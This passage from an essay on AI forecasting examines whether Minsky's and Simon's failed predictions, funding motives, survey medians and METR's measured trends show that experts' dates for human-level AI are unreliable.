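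Her list makes early researchers look more united than they were. In the same year as his remark about robots, Shannon doubted that existing computers were the right kind of machine to imitate a brain. Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate Simon's forecast too. He points out that Simon expected humans to keep a "comparative advantage" in rough manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services. But a person can have a comparative advantage at a job that a machine could do better, if the machine's advantage is greater in other work. Simon's explanation therefore softens his forecast about jobs but hardly changes what he expected machines to be able to do.

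Mitchell has better evidence in recent forecasts that had clear dates and failed. Elon Musk promised in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million fully self-driving cars on the road within a year, and several car companies had also set 2020 as their target.

But one of her examples of optimism seems close to right as of December 2026. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, predicted in 2008 that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. People still disagree about the definition of human level. Still, anyone who ignored every confident date from an AI researcher would have ignored his too.

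The DeepMind researchers instead quote Simon's failed forecast to show that predicting technology is hard, so people should be uncertain about when human-level AI will arrive. This is a more careful use of the history than treating it as a reason to expect a long wait. Simon's and Minsky's failures are evidence that experts can be too sure of a date, but we can't learn from them how close the systems of 2026 are to any particular goal.

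### Did Minsky promise AI to win funding?

Booß-Bavnbek, a mathematician at Roskilde University in Denmark, makes this accusation in an essay on teaching mathematics in rural schools. He calls Minsky's textbook the founding manifesto of AI because of its willingness "to promise everything funding agencies may wish". He says this "propaganda" brought in money for years, mostly from the US Department of Defense.

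He offers no evidence of Minsky's motive, and the order of events counts against his claim. ARPA had funded Minsky's group since 1963, four years before the book came out, and the December 1970 funding proposal includes no predicted date for human-level machine intelligence.

J.C.R. Licklider, who first directed ARPA's money to the project, didn't need a promise either. In 1960, two years before he took charge of the agency's computing office, he published a paper about people and computers working closely together. Muehlhauser quotes Licklider's report of an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership between people and computers, which left 15 years to use it, but he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He evidently thought computing research was worth paying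 for even if AI took centuries.

The best evidence for the accusation comes from Patrick Winston, who succeeded Minsky as head of the laboratory in 1972. He told *Fortune* in 1982 that when money for AI was hard to get, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". This admission from an insider makes the motive credible for the field in general. But Winston named nobody, and money was not hard to get at MIT in the 1960s. His description fits much better with the years after Congress restricted ARPA in 1973, when both quotations were already in print.

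Sincere optimism is a simpler explanation for the 1967 forecast. According to a 1983 book that Muehlhauser quotes, early researchers believed that a few principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour and that studying chess could reveal them. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* adds that people who expect quick progress are more likely to join the field. Researchers who work on general intelligence gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers did. Some of that gap may reflect better knowledge, but a field that attracts optimists can produce forecasts that are too early without anyone lying to a sponsor.

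Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent. They do so whether or not the forecaster wants the money, so even proof that Minsky's forecast helped his laboratory would not show why he made it.

### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

Sarma and colleagues describe a "persistent 15-to-25-year horizon bias", meaning that experts predict human-level AI in about two decades no matter when they are asked. They attribute it to early surveys, but the paper they cite relied mainly on Armstrong and Sotala's collection of public statements. The results of the large surveys are different.

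| Year of survey | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 2022 | 50 |
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

Only the latest survey falls in the range. The 1972 question was worded differently, but the questions in the other three surveys were much the same, and across those three the expected wait fell by almost half in seven years. If experts were just repeating "twenty years" out of habit, the expected wait would have stayed the same.

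The public statements support the joke only for some groups of forecasters. After Grace found the spreadsheet error, Armstrong sorted the forecasts again by the forecaster's occupation. The predicted date was 10 to 25 years ahead in 54 percent of forecasts by specialists in general intelligence, 47 percent of those by futurists and 27 percent of those by other AI researchers. Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse.

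Experts also made few such forecasts between 1971 and 1992. Muehlhauser found only three in the collection from those years, two by Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. He thinks that by the mid-1970s most researchers had learned from the failures of the previous decade.

Armstrong and Sotala mention a cynical explanation for the supposed habit. Someone who predicts success in about twenty years can claim to be working on something important, and will probably retire before anyone can check. In *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, AI Impacts judges the evidence for this to be weak. The explanation doesn't fit Minsky either. He was about 40 in 1967 and would have been at most 70 when the forecast came due, and he was still answering questions about AI in his eighties. It fits the *Life* quotation even less, because that forecast of three to eight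 years could be checked much sooner.

### Which forecasts people remember

Muehlhauser concludes that the hype of 1956 to 1973 was real, but that people often exaggerate it. The vast majority of early AI papers don't discuss when machines might match people. He suggests that many researchers may have been more doubtful than Simon and Minsky but had less reason to write about their doubts.

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* explains how this can distort the record. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will discuss it, but the others may not mention it. Collections of predictions can also leave out explicit doubts. The futurist Ray Kurzweil bet that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for human in conversation. The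 software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet against him, but the original collection counted only Kurzweil's side as a prediction. AI Impacts thinks that effects like these help explain why public statements give earlier dates than surveys do.

Looking only at failed forecasts also makes short-range forecasts seem more common than they were. If equal numbers of people had predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, and it had not arrived by the end of 2010, all three groups of ten-year forecasts would have failed, but only two of the twenty-year groups and one of the thirty-year groups. Ten-year forecasts would make up half of the failures but only a third of all forecasts. AI Impacts uses a similar example to criticise Armstrong and Sotala, who had inferred from the failed forecasts that recent ones were probably just as flawed.

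Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed forecasts, lists both of Minsky's quotations. Such a list can show that experts have made bad mistakes, but not how often they make them, because it omits successful and cautious forecasts. Hardly anyone quotes Licklider's cautious "10 or 500", for example.

### Demonstrations and measured trends

Minsky based his 1967 forecast on a handful of programs, without measurements of how quickly programs in general were improving. Forecasters today have several such measurements. Sarma and colleagues consider the growth of computing power and investment robust signals, but they have less confidence in scaling laws, the regular pattern in which a model's errors shrink as developers add computing power and data.

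Another measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Sarma and colleagues report that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In December 2025 METR estimated a length of nearly five hours for a new model, which was above the trend. Forecasters who had relied on the trend could therefore see within a year that it had been too cautious, whereas Minsky had to wait decades to learn how wrong he was.

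Quick feedback of this kind is one of the conditions that Armstrong and Sotala list for good expert judgement. They also distinguish progress that comes from steady work, which people predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea. As an example of the second kind, they give the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and say that mathematicians have seldom tried to predict when it would be solved.

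A measured trend therefore supports a date for human-level AI only if steady work is enough to achieve it. Moravec and Waltz were already extrapolating from computer power decades ago, but they had to assume that good enough programs would follow. Sarma and colleagues still consider forecasts of specific dates unreliable. But Minsky had no measurements like today's, so someone who rejects a current forecast because he was wrong has to explain why those measurements don't matter.

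### How much two statements can support

Suppose a reader initially thinks it equally likely that experts' confident short-term forecasts come true half the time or one time in ten. After one failure, the probability of the one-in-ten rate rises from 50 to 64 percent, because 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) is about 0.64. A second, independent failure would raise it to 76 percent.

The *Life* quotation can't add that much evidence, because it concerns nearly the same event as the 1967 forecast and Minsky probably never said it in the form that *Life* printed. Even the 64 percent is too high for a reader who found the 1967 forecast in a list of failures. Such a list would include some confident expert whether experts were usually right or usually wrong, so finding Minsky there is almost no evidence of how reliable experts are.

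Minsky's case is better evidence for the narrower claim that expertise in building AI systems doesn't prevent a person from being badly overconfident about how soon they will improve. In 1967 few people knew more about AI than he did, and he was convinced of something that turned out to be wrong by decades.
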